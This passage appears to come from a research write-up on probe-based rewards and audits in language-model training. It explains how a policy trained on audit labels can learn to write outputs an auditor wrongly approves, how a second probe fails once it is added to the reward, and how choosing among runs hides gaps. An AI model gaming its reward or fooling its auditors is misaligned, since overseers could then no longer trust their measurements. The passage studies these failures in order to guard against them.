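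They also predict each answer's baseline from a different answer to the same prompt. A variant without this separation averaged 40.7% accuracy on mathematics tests instead of 50.1%. The variant also sampled one answer per prompt instead of two, but the result suggests that a probe can distort training even when it isn't the reward.

Adding audit labels to the reward trains the policy to get the auditor's approval, so it can learn to write outputs that the auditor wrongly approves. The audit would then show a small gap even if both the probe and the auditor were wrong.

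A second probe works as a check only while nobody trains on it. If researchers add its score to the reward, training will favour outputs that score highly on both probes, and agreement between them will no longer be evidence of quality. Even outside the reward, the second probe may fail as a check if it relies on the same features as the first. Sahoo and Shenk's run included a diagnostic score with no weight in training, but it depended mostly on length, which the reward also favoured. The diagnostic score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed, and by the end nearly all responses received almost the same score. A second probe should therefore have labels from a different source and, if possible, use another layer or another model.

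Researchers can also weaken an audit by choosing among runs. If they train many policies and keep the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by luck. They can correct for this by measuring the gap again with new labels for the chosen policy, provided they don't use the new result to choose again.
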